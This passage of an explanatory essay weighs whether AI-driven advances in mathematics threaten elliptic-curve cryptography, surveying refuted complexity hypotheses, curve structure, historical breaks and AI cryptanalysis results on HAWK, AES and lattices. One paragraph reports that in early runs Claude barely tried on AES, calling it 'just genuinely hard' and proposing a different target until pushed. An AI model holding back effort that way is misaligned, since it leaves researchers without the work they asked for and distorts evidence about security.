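This is the best precedent for what Drake fears. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Bill Gasarch, Fortnow's co-blogger, published an old draft listing his reasons for believing the 3SUM hypothesis. The first was that many people had tried and failed to beat n², which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. People believe the elliptic-curve problem is hard for much the same reason, though cryptographers have probably tried harder to solve it, given what a success would be worth.

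The size of the improvement is a much worse precedent. If someone lowered the exponent in Pollard's attack by the same proportion as the exponent for 3SUM, secp256k1's security would drop from 128 bits to about 127.95. Complexity theorists count even a reduction this small as a refutation because their hypotheses rule out any fixed reduction in the exponent.

First improvements sometimes lead to bigger ones. On 17 November Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, presented a different algorithm that also beats n². They extended it to versions of the problem that ask for five, seven or any larger odd count of numbers, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams had been unable to improve. Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with a weaker one that sets the limit at n^1.5, and joked that it would last until AI got to n^1.499999.

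The faster algorithm for 3SUM also led to faster algorithms for dozens of other problems. For years, researchers had shown that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another, mostly to argue that the problems were hard. These links work in only one direction, though. Nobody yet has a similarly improved method for deciding whether three of n points lie on a line, because researchers had shown only that this problem is at least as hard as 3SUM.

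### The Unique Games Conjecture

Another result in OpenAI's release pointed in the opposite direction. It concerned the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. The conjecture is about puzzles in which each point in a network must get one of a fixed set of colours, and each link has a rule under which the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. It holds that, unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm can reliably tell puzzles where some colouring obeys nearly every rule from puzzles where no colouring obeys more than a few.

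The conjecture matters because it limits how well many practical optimisation problems can be solved. Standard methods for these problems find answers guaranteed to be fairly close to the best, and the conjecture implies that doing even slightly better is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose answers are quick to check. OpenAI's model proved it, with a version of the proof in Lean. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, is a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years, and he reports that many of her colleagues had doubted the conjecture was true. She told him that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was unreadable without help from AI.

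So AI does not always overturn the belief that a problem is hard. But the proof gives little reassurance that wallets are secure, because it does not concern discrete logarithms. Nobody has shown that the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem is NP-hard, and most specialists think it is not. A fast algorithm for it could therefore exist even if P and NP are different and the Unique Games Conjecture is true.

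### The exponential time hypothesis

Three weeks after Drake's post, a much better-known assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, was disproved. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables makes every clause of a logical formula true. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis allows for cleverer methods but holds that they all take at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed number c greater than zero.

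OpenAI announced a refutation in the last week of October. In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Fortnow gives the new running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n), ignoring less important factors. The exponent divided by n approaches zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any positive constant c. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic soon published its own paper.

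The algorithm is subexponential but useless at any realistic size. If the unstated constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, then with 65,536 variables, log n is 16 and log log n is 4. The exponent is therefore n × 4/4, which is no better than trying every choice. The exponent falls to n/2 only when there are 2²⁵⁶ variables.

OpenAI had told Impagliazzo, Paturi and the complexity theorist Ryan Williams about the result before publishing it, and in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH* they invited colleagues to help study it. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a further simplification on 28 November. According to kjfriedo's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* ("Subexponential attacks on the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm have appeared"), researchers in Bochum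 also built on the refutation in a new algorithm for discrete logarithms on elliptic curves.

The refutation does not speed up every hard problem. Fortnow points out that it does not help with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of a set of cities. A programmer can rewrite that problem as a 3-SAT formula, but the formula has so many more variables that the saving disappears.

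On 1 November, Gasarch reviewed how his favourite assumptions had fared. Three "had a bad month": the two from early October and the exponential time hypothesis. A fourth, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true. This is alarming for anyone who trusts unproved assumptions, but the sample is small and includes only problems where AI succeeded, since failed attempts rarely make the news.

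### The Riemann hypothesis and other proofs

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that all the important points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line. Bernhard Riemann had shown that these points determine how the prime numbers are spaced. Häggström (2026), in *What I write about the day after the most earth-shattering event*, noted that OpenAI's October release already included a proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, completed a proof of the full hypothesis.

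*167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) explains why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did not threaten encryption, though the news sounded ominous because primes are central to RSA. The theorem describes how primes are spread out in general and does not help anyone find the two that multiply to a given number. Mathematicians had also been assuming the hypothesis for decades. An attacker with a method that worked only if the hypothesis was true could have used it without waiting for a proof.

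The version relevant to elliptic curves is even older. Helmut Hasse proved in the 1930s that the number of points on an elliptic curve modulo p differs from p + 1 by at most 2√p. The toy curve modulo 43 could therefore have anywhere from 31 to 57 points, and it has 31. Cryptographers have relied on Hasse's theorem since they began using elliptic curves.

Later in November, AI systems proved that some calculations cannot be done quickly. One is the permanent, a number calculated from an n-by-n grid much like the determinant but with only plus signs. Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that no method built purely from additions and multiplications can calculate it in a number of steps that grows as a fixed power of n, as Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The next day OpenAI proved that its own 2.25 exponent for matrix multiplication is the best possible. In *HOLY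 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) found this proof even more shocking than the algorithm that achieved the exponent.

AI is still far from proving that elliptic curves are safe, though such proofs raise the hope that it might one day. For a grid with 1,000 rows and columns, Anthropic's lower bound is about half a million operations if its hidden constant is 1, while the best known method needs about 10³⁰¹. The bound also covers only one restricted type of calculation, like the theorem about generic attacks on curves.

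### Which results resemble a break?

A faster algorithm changes what a computer can do, while a new proof only establishes that something is true. Refuting a hardness assumption also changes what a computer can do, at least when the refutation is an algorithm, as all three refutations here were. A break of ECDSA would be a refutation of this kind. The savings below ignore differences in overhead.

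| Result | Public before Drake's post? | Type | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Yes | New proof | None |
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | New proof | None |
| Integer multiplication | Yes | Faster algorithm | Less than one part in a trillion |
| Matrix multiplication | Yes | Faster algorithm | About threefold for 10,000 rows |
| 3SUM | Yes | Refuted assumption | 1.1% for a million numbers |
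| Shortest paths | Yes | Refuted assumption | 0.7% for a million places |
| Exponential time hypothesis | No, late October | Refuted assumption | None at 65,536 variables, if the constant is 1 |
| Riemann hypothesis | No, November | New proof | None |
| Hardness of the permanent | No, November | New proof | None |

The most famous results in the table are proofs, which would not help an attacker. The refuted assumptions are closer to Drake's subject, but the largest saving in the table is a factor of three. That saving was in matrix multiplication, where the old record was never a hardness assumption.

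## Why might elliptic curves fall when hash functions do not?

Drake thinks elliptic curves are more vulnerable than hash functions because curves "carry rich structure". His examples are Schoof's point counting, the Frobenius map and pairings. Designers of hash functions, by contrast, try to leave as little structure as they can.

Structure here means a reliable relation between a calculation's inputs and outputs. On the toy curve, 2G + 4G is always 6G, and anyone can add the two points without knowing that the multipliers were 2 and 4. SHA-256 has no comparable relation, so the hashes of 2 and 4 don't help anyone compute the hash of 6. ECDSA depends on this relation because the checker verifies a signature by adding multiples of G and Q.

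Many cryptographers make the same distinction. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quotes Bruce Schneier, who describes public-key cryptography as "all number theory" and symmetric cryptography, in which both sides share one secret key, as "so much nonlinear muddle". John D. Cook's *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (2026) groups the hash function SHA-256 with symmetric cryptography. SHA-256 shuffles, combines and adds blocks of bits for 64 rounds, and designers can add more rounds if they are worried about its security. With elliptic curves, they can only choose a larger curve, which would help little against a really fast algorithm for breaking it.

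### Schoof's algorithm and the Frobenius map

The Frobenius map raises both coordinates of a point to the power p. It doesn't move any point that a wallet uses, because a whole number raised to the power p has the same remainder as the original number when divided by p. For example, 2⁴³ has remainder 2 when divided by 43. But the curve's equation also has solutions in larger number systems, much as some equations have complex solutions as well as real ones, and the map moves those extra points.

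If you apply the map to any point twice, subtract t times the result of applying it once, and add p times the original point, you get zero. The number t is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve, so for the toy curve it is 44 − 31 = 13. For a point P that the map leaves unchanged, the rule gives P − 13P + 43P = 31P = 0, as expected on a curve with 31 points.

In 1985 René Schoof used this rule to count points without listing them. His algorithm finds the remainder when t is divided by each of several small primes. For a prime such as 5, it takes points that give zero when multiplied by 5 and tests which remainder makes the rule work. Lecture notes from MIT (2017) prove that the test gives the right answer. By Hasse's theorem, t must lie between −13 and 13 for the toy curve. Dividing t by 2, 3 and 5 leaves remainders of 1, 1 and 3, which fit only 13 in that range. For a 256-bit curve,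 the 27 primes up to 103 are enough to determine t, which can have 39 digits.

Cryptographers count the points on elliptic curves to choose safe ones. If the count is a product of small primes, an attacker can solve a small discrete logarithm problem for each prime and combine the answers, so designers look for curves whose count is prime or nearly prime. *Safe curves for elliptic-curve cryptography* (Bernstein and Lange, 2024) cites a 1998 program that checked 3,569 curves over a 240-bit prime in 52 hours on a desktop processor and found 16 with a prime number of points.

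Schoof's algorithm has therefore made elliptic curves safer. The number of points on secp256k1 is public, and an attacker can learn from it how many possible keys there are but not which one is right. The algorithm does support Drake more generally, because it shows that structure can make a hopeless calculation on a curve quick. But it's doubtful how much can be inferred from that about finding d. MIT's *Generic algorithms for the discrete logarithm problem* (2019) points out that counting points is easier than finding d even for methods that ignore the curve's structure.

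The Frobenius map has helped attackers directly, but only on other kinds of curve. Some older standards include curves whose coordinates come from a field with 2¹⁶³ elements instead of the remainders modulo a prime. On some of these curves the map does move the points, which makes signing faster but also lets an attacker treat up to 163 points as one. *Elliptic Curve Cryptography* (Koblitz, Koblitz and Menezes, 2008) gives the attacker's speed-up as the square root of that number, which is about 13, or less than four bits of security.

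### Pairings

A pairing takes two points and returns a number in a finite field, a finite number system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. Multiplying one of the points by d raises the result to the power d. If e is the pairing and S is a suitable second point, then e(dG, S) = e(G, S)^d. An attacker can therefore replace the curve problem with the ordinary discrete logarithm problem of finding the exponent d, for which much faster methods exist.

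The drawback for the attacker is the size of the field, which has p^k elements. Here k, the embedding degree, is the smallest positive integer for which n divides p^k − 1. For the toy curve, k is 30, so the attacker would have to work in a field of about 10⁴⁹ elements to find one of 31 possible keys. For secp256k1, k is a 77-digit number, so no computer could store a single element of the field.

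Supersingular curves have a very small k. Over a prime field, they have exactly p + 1 points, which makes k at most 2. Early authors liked them as examples because nobody had to count the points. Alfred Menezes, Tatsuaki Okamoto and Scott Vanstone showed how to attack them with pairings, in work that became known in 1991 and appeared in a journal in 1993. Koblitz and colleagues, one of whom had used such curves in his books and articles, describe the discovery as chastening. Bernstein and Lange estimate that when k is 2, p needs about 1,500 bits to give 128 bits of security. The chance that a randomly chosen 256-bit curve is supersingular is only about 1 in 2¹²⁸.

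Cryptographers later found uses for pairings. Ethereum's validators sign with BLS, a scheme that compresses many signatures into one short one and uses a pairing to check it. EconoTimes reports that many Ethereum applications also use a pairing curve called BN254 for SNARKs, which are short proofs that someone did a calculation correctly. Pairing curves need a small k to make the pairing practical to compute. BN254 has k = 12 and a 254-bit prime, which gives a field of about 3,048 bits. Progress on either curves or finite fields would endanger these systems, so Drake's example applies much more to them than to the signatures on ordinary payments.

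### The shortcut map on secp256k1

Bitcoin's curve has one unusual piece of structure, known as the GLV endomorphism after Robert Gallant, Robert Lambert and Scott Vanstone. The toy curve has it too. Multiplying a point's x-coordinate by 6 and keeping y the same gives another point on the curve, because 6³ = 216 leaves remainder 1 modulo 43, so x³ does not change. This takes G = (2, 12) to (12, 12), which is 5G. The same operation multiplies every point on the curve by 5, and it requires only one ordinary multiplication.

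Wallet software can use this to save time. Since 23 = 3 + 4 × 5, a program can calculate 23G as 3 × (2, 12) + 4 × (12, 12), which uses much smaller multipliers. On secp256k1, the equivalent map replaces one 256-bit multiplier with two of about 128 bits. The program can do the doublings for both together, which roughly halves the number of doublings.

The map also helps an attacker slightly. Applying it twice turns G into 25G, and changing the sign of y turns any point into its negative. The six points G, 5G, 25G and their negatives therefore form a family, recognisable because y is always 12 or 31. Pollard's search can look for two points in the same family instead of two identical points, which reduces the expected work by a factor of the square root of six. Pairing each point with its negative works on every curve, and the usual estimate of about 2¹²⁸ steps already includes that saving.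 The map itself reduces the work by a further factor of the square root of three, or 0.8 bits, lowering secp256k1's security from 127.8 bits to 127.0.

Cryptographers have known about this 0.8-bit loss since about 2000. EconoTimes says the map "may increase exposure", which is true but could refer to this loss or to some future attack. Bernstein and Lange see no mechanism in the literature for a larger speed-up. They still recommend avoiding such curves because their security is more complicated to analyze, but admit that a better attack might work on the more usual curves instead.

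### Schemes that structure did break

Researchers have used structure to break several systems that cryptographers once thought secure. The table draws on Koblitz and colleagues, AI Frontiers (for SIKE), and Bernstein's chronology in *Is elliptic-curve cryptography safe?* (2025).

| System | Published | What the attack uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supersingular curves | 1993 | A pairing into a small field | Subexponential attack |
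| High-genus curves, a more complicated relative | 1994 | A supply of "small" elements | Subexponential attack |
| Curves with exactly p points | 1998–99 | A map into addition modulo p | Almost immediate break |
| Some curves over non-prime fields | 1998–2012 | Smaller fields inside the main one | Faster attacks, some subexponential |
| SIKE, an encryption scheme | 2022 | Extra points that users publish | Break in about an hour on a PC |

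The most drastic attack works on curves with exactly p points. It converts each point into a number modulo p, and the number for Q is d times the number for G, so a single division gives the private key. Standards now exclude these curves, and secp256k1 is not one of them. Bernstein points out that people had proposed some of the weak curves for real use, including one with exactly p points.

Neal Koblitz suggested high-genus curves for cryptography in 1989, expecting that a more complicated object would be at least as hard to attack. Five years later Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang found a subexponential algorithm, because the extra complexity provided a natural set of small building blocks. Koblitz and his co-authors later called his reasoning a "rookie mistake". Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, cited the result in 1997 as a reason to suspect elliptic curves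 too. Researchers later found related attacks on some elliptic curves over non-prime fields, but before Drake's warning nobody had published one that worked on ordinary curves over prime fields.

SIKE also uses elliptic curves, and it had passed several rounds of NIST's evaluation of post-quantum schemes when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it. Their attack did not weaken ECDSA, because SIKE's secret is a route from one curve to another through maps called isogenies. The attack relied on a theorem from 1997. The theorem's age is more relevant to concerns about AI than SIKE's use of curves, because a system familiar with the whole mathematical literature might find other connections between old theorems and cryptographic schemes.

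Ordinary curves over prime fields have a far better record. Apart from small savings in arithmetic, the only improvement published between 1985 and the announcements that followed Drake's warning that applied to almost all of them was a speedup by a factor of √2, which comes from pairing each point with its negative and reduces security by half a bit. Bernstein and Lange trace the square-root attack to a 1971 paper by Daniel Shanks and find that, for curves that meet their criteria, the best later methods still need more than half as many additions as his.

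Mathematicians have tried to use this structure in attacks. In 1998 Joseph Silverman outlined one he called xedni calculus ("index" backwards), which tried to find useful relations between points by moving them from the finite curve to a related curve over the fractions. It worried specialists for a while, but they showed that it would be slower than Pollard's method. The obstacle was another part of the structure, a measure of size called the height function, which guarantees that a curve over the fractions has very few small points. Koblitz called it a "golden shield". Drake's argument leaves out the possibility that the rich theory of curves can also explain why an attack fails.

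### Why RSA keys are longer

RSA and ordinary discrete logarithms have long been vulnerable to subexponential attacks. The main family of methods, index calculus, works because many whole numbers factor into small primes.

The powers of 3 modulo 43, for example, repeat after 42 steps. Suppose an attacker has worked out that 2 equals 3²⁷ modulo 43. Since 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, its exponent must be 27 + 27 + 1 = 55, or 13 after subtracting 42. 19 is not a product of 2s and 3s, but multiplying it by 3 five times gives 16 modulo 43, which is 2⁴. Its exponent is therefore 4 × 27 − 5 = 103, or 19 after subtracting 42 twice. With a table of exponents for enough small primes, an attacker can find the exponent of any other number by multiplying it by 3 until the result factors into primes in the table.

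When Victor Miller proposed elliptic curves for cryptography, he argued that this method was unlikely to work on them. A point such as (7, 7) is not a product of smaller points in any useful sense, and no good substitute for small primes was known. Elliptic-curve cryptography exists mainly because curves lack this structure, which attackers can exploit in ordinary modular arithmetic even though that arithmetic looks simpler.

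The history of index calculus is a reason for caution about claims that an attack is the "best known". When Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced public-key cryptography in 1976, they wrote that the best known algorithm for their discrete logarithm problem took about the square root of q steps, where q is the size of the field. Bernstein and Lange note that Maurice Kraitchik had published a much faster one in 1922. Later researchers repeatedly improved it, and by the 1990s the number field sieve, a descendant of these methods, had reduced the security of a k-bit RSA key from roughly the square root of k to roughly its cube root, ignoring constants and smaller factors.

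Users responded with longer keys, which is why RSA needs 3,072 bits to match a 256-bit curve and, according to NIST's guidance, 15,360 to match a 512-bit curve. Discrete logarithms in fields with 2ᵐ elements proved even easier to compute, and in 2020 researchers computed one in a field of 30,750 bits. Elliptic curves have shorter keys because they have resisted attack better, but this also leaves them less margin if someone finds a better attack. A curve attack whose running time grew like that of the number field sieve would make a 256-bit key very weak.

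### Hash functions that failed

Lack of structure has not always protected hash functions. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published collisions (pairs of different inputs with the same output) for MD5, a hash function then in wide use. In 2017 researchers from the Dutch institute CWI and Google produced two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. This took about 2⁶³ steps, compared with 2⁸⁰ for the standard search, so SHA-1 had lost 17 bits of security against collisions, while ordinary curves had lost half a bit to general attacks. Muddled ciphers have failed too. Bernstein's example is RC4, which was popular, standardised and the subject of many papers, but still let attackers recover messages.

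On this record, Lindell's objection to Drake is correct: hash functions have broken more often than curves. But the kind of break matters, because finding a collision is much easier than working back from a hash to an unknown input. Nobody has a practical way to do the latter, even for MD5. An attacker would have to solve that harder problem to get a public key from a Bitcoin address. Also, many of the broken hash functions were early designs, and their successors have larger outputs and more mixing.

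AI has already had some success against both kinds of cryptography. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, in July 2026. This cut the work of recovering a key in the smallest test version from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, and the designers withdrew the scheme. The model also attacked AES, the standard symmetric cipher, but only in a simplified form. Drake's argument would predict this pattern, though two cases are very little evidence.

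An attack on an elliptic curve much faster than Pollard's method would have to use the curve's structure, because that method is already close to the best possible without it. But all elliptic curves have rich structure, and since 1985 attackers have found almost nothing in it that they can use against ordinary curves. The argument is a good guide to where a sudden collapse is more likely, but not to when one might come.

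### Drake's ranking of targets

EconoTimes reported on 2 December that Drake had singled out "algebraic cryptography", in which he included elliptic curves, lattices and isogenies, as particularly vulnerable to AI. His ranking puts RSA ahead of both kinds of discrete logarithm. The article gives no reasons for this order, but the history of index calculus supports it. Attackers already have a subexponential method for RSA and have improved it several times.

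RSA also has a smaller security margin. A 2,048-bit key, a common size, has about 112 bits of security, so it would have to lose 52 bits to reach Drake's danger level of about 60, compared with 68 for secp256k1. People are also factoring larger RSA challenge numbers. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that in September Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number in ten days, using about 30 GPU-years and software that Claude had helped adapt. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents reduced the cost of attacking obsolete 1,024-bit keys, while keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

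Bitcoin and Ethereum payments do not use RSA, so breaking RSA would not directly expose a wallet. Past advances in factoring soon led to similar advances on discrete logarithms in finite fields, because index calculus works for both problems, but they did not carry over to ordinary elliptic curves.

In early December, signs emerged that Drake had the order wrong. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) inferred from a new National Security Agency advisory that 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker" than people had thought, while RSA might do as a stopgap. He presents this as reading between the lines, and the passages he quotes do not name a broken curve. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the claim that the discovery does not affect RSA. If both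 claims are right, elliptic curves gave way before RSA despite their better record.

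## Does skill at mathematics carry over to breaking codes?

Torpey thought the sharpest reply to Drake came from Coinbase's Yehuda Lindell, who is also a professor of computer science at Bar-Ilan University. Lindell said there was "no evidence whatsoever" of a break as of 8 October. He also wrote that there was "no logical basis whatsoever" for inferring a danger to elliptic curves from AI's success in mathematics.

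He is right that skill at mathematics doesn't imply skill at breaking codes. A proof only has to work once, while a codebreaker needs a procedure that works on any key and finishes in a useful time, and such a procedure may not exist. But Drake only needs success in mathematics to make success in codebreaking more likely. The two jobs use much of the same knowledge, and by October there was already some evidence from real cryptographic schemes.

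In the same debate, Rob Hamilton of AnchorWatch asked which open problems, apart from the discrete logarithm problem and P versus NP, would break ECDSA if someone solved them. Torpey reports no answer from Drake, and few of the famous problems that AI had solved by then come close to breaking ECDSA. An AI system would probably have to work on the discrete logarithm problem directly.

Stone cites two more opinions from a report by The Block on 8 October. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at the wallet maker Trezor, noted that no credible published research had undermined the mathematics of ECDSA. That was true, but Drake's argument was partly about unpublished research. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, shared Drake's concerns.

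Stone doesn't give Green's reasons, but Green had explained his view of the subject ten weeks earlier in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026). He wrote that public-key cryptography needs mathematical problems that are easy to compute in one direction and hard in the other. People have found only a handful, including the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. He thought too few specialists had studied these problems for anyone to be certain that no better attacks remain. He was more worried about the newer problems than about curves, and said he was not panicking "so far".

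### The attack on HAWK

Green was responding to the best evidence then available, the attack by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the signature scheme HAWK. HAWK was a serious candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signatures and had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. The Hacker News (2026) reports that NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round in May, and that HAWK was the only one built on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

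Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) says the attack halves HAWK's effective key size, so a user would need keys twice as long for the same protection. HAWK comes in three sizes, none of which had been deployed. The attack makes only the smallest, HAWK-256, practical to break, reducing the expected work by a factor of about 67 million. That version exists only for researchers to practise attacking. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024, the sizes meant for real use, remain impractical to break, although HAWK-1024 now offers roughly the protection that its designers had expected from HAWK-512.

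The human contribution was small. The researcher in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked together, with access to published papers and mathematical software. One copy rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, but another made it work. Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees.

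The attack was easy to check because it runs from start to finish. Green says it takes a few hours on HAWK-256, and anyone with the code can see whether it recovers the key. Anthropic also consulted academics and sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, a month before publishing it.

This is a fairly direct case of mathematical skill turning into an attack, because Claude found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. Earlier researchers had proved that this kind of symmetry would help an attacker, but had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. Green thought the most worrying thing was that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools.

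An elliptic curve might have a similar undiscovered weakness, but specialists have had much longer to look for one. The symmetry they know of on Bitcoin's curve, the shortcut map, reduces an attacker's work by only 0.8 bits, compared with 26 bits for the attack on HAWK-256.

### AES and other ciphers

Anthropic's second result was on AES-128, a version of the AES cipher that scrambles its input in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Claude improved an attack on a seven-round version by a factor of 200 to 800, or about eight to ten bits.

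The improved attack is still far from practical. Green says it would take 2⁸⁹ cipher operations, and the attacker must first get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choosing. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than a million billion years. Green considers the result a modest advance on work from 2013 and doubts whether all of the speed-up is real, because nobody can run the attack to check. This result, too, cost about $100,000, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

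In the first runs, Claude barely tried. It reported that AES was "just genuinely hard" and suggested changing the target. The researcher told it, in a few short, badly spelled messages, to stop looking for easy results and aim for something worth publishing. About three days after the last message, it had the main idea behind its result, and by the end it had written a billion tokens. If a model assumes from the start that a scheme can't be broken, its failure to break the scheme may therefore be weak evidence that the scheme is secure. The literature on elliptic curves would give a model strong reason to make that assumption.

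Anthropic also described several preliminary results:

| Target | Version attacked | Previous best attack | Claude's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK | Smallest test size | 2⁶⁴ operations | 2³⁸ operations |
| AES-128 | 7 of 10 rounds | Published in 2013 | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, a cipher for small devices | 13 of 24 rounds | 2⁸⁶ operations | Under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, a cipher | 6 of 32 rounds | 2⁹⁰ decryptions | Practical to run |
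| Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1 | Not stated | Not stated | Less than 10 times faster |

The result on LEA is the most dramatic in the table. At a few billion steps a second, a desktop computer performs about 2⁴³ steps in an hour, so the attack saved more than 40 bits. LEA is a muddled, unstructured cipher, the kind Drake and Green both expect to hold up better than public-key schemes. But the attack reaches only 13 of LEA's 24 rounds. Cutting a cipher's rounds removes most of the muddle that protects it, and secp256k1 has no comparable safety margin.

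The gains seem to be larger partly when a target had received less attention. AES and SHA-1 are among the most studied designs, and the gains there were ten bits at most. The gains were much larger for HAWK and the reduced version of LEA, which had received less scrutiny. Elliptic curves have been a target for four decades, so if this pattern holds, the improvement would be small.

One exception is McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption scheme, which is built on error-correcting codes and had survived for nearly 50 years. AI Frontiers reports that in August 2026 researchers published an attack that, by preliminary estimates, reduced the computation needed to find a key to below the security levels NIST requires. The researchers acknowledged help from AI in their proof. A scheme can fall below such a threshold and still require far too much computation for anyone to break, but the attack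 makes it harder to share Lindell's confidence in "decades old" assumptions.

### Where the government's curves came from

Nine days after Drake's post, Anthropic published the result of a historical investigation with ECDSA in its title, but some listeners took it as the confirmation they were expecting. Stone reports that on the podcast Moonshots, co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross said it showed that leading models could probably carry out "astonishing inversion attacks" on cryptographic systems.

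The US government's standard curves, such as P-256, date from the late 1990s. Their designers hashed a "seed", a string of 20 bytes, to get one of the numbers in each curve's equation. Starting from an arbitrary seed is supposed to show that nobody picked the curve for a hidden weakness. But the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them, leaving room for suspicion that it tried many until one gave a curve that only it knew how to break. According to the most popular story, Jerry Solinas, a mathematician at the agency, hashed a joke about deserving a pay rise and later forgot the wording.

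Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) explains that the agency actually generated the seeds with drand48, a simple random number generator available on many computers, which it started with the current time in seconds. Faridi (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*, says an internal research version of Claude worked this out in under 30 minutes, after an employee posed the problem without mentioning the story about the joke.

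Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed the finding by writing his own version of the program. He had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, and Anthropic's team donated it to charity. The procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the agency published, and nobody knows why the agency skipped the others. Valsorda still thinks the discovery strengthens confidence in the curves.

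This result has almost nothing in common with finding a private key. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, or 2²⁶, so once someone has guessed the right generator, a laptop can try every starting time. Pollard's attack on secp256k1, Bitcoin's curve, takes 2¹²⁸ steps. The result also does not concern that curve, which has no published seed. Anthropic called it a "fun closing chapter" that required no action, and said it was not an attack on the curves or a weakness in them.

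Even so, the reasoning involved might occasionally help with a cryptographic problem too. Experts had spent years trying to reconstruct a sentence that had never existed, and Claude did well because it considered a more ordinary explanation.

### A quantum attack on lattices

The most important of Anthropic's cryptographic results up to the end of November concerned the schemes meant to replace elliptic curves. NIST has standardised two based on "structured" lattices, ML-KEM for agreeing on encryption keys and ML-DSA for signatures. These lattices have a repeating algebraic pattern that makes keys smaller and calculations faster. According to *Anthropic’s quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind both standards, and said the attack posed no real-world risk to today's security.

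Anthropic had shown the work to outside cryptographers two weeks earlier, and their conclusions appeared on 30 November as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The new algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time. For a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, the running time is n raised to a power proportional to log n, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential.

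If the constant of proportionality were 1, the attack would take 256⁸ steps, or 2⁶⁴, for n = 256, since log n is 8 in base 2. Doubling n to 512 would raise that to 512⁹, or 2⁸¹, adding only 17 bits of security. Against an exponential attack, doubling n would roughly double the security in bits. Cryptographers take the result seriously as theory because of this difference.

The actual constant is much larger. The review group estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest standard versions, which puts the constant above 15. Older attacks need far less computation and are already impractical. The standards also keep n at 256 and add blocks to reach higher security levels, so the newly discovered weakness at large n does not directly apply to them.

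Anthropic also reported the limits of its work. Using its models, it found no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and none in quantum attacks on unstructured lattices. Some of its other findings put unstructured lattices on a firmer theoretical footing. Drake's warning was also about attacks by ordinary computers, but on elliptic-curve cryptography, which is a different family of public-key schemes.

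However, the review group mentions in a footnote separate attacks on structured lattices that do run on ordinary computers, which other researchers derived from OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis. These attacks are only "slightly subexponential", and the group does not suggest that they endanger anyone. But OpenAI had announced the refutation only in late October, as a result about logical formulas, and about a month later it had led to a theoretical weakness in cryptography. Researchers in Bochum also used the result for elliptic curves. This is probably the best counterexample to Lindell's objection. The result carried over to cryptography because the refutation was itself an algorithm, which other people could build into their own.

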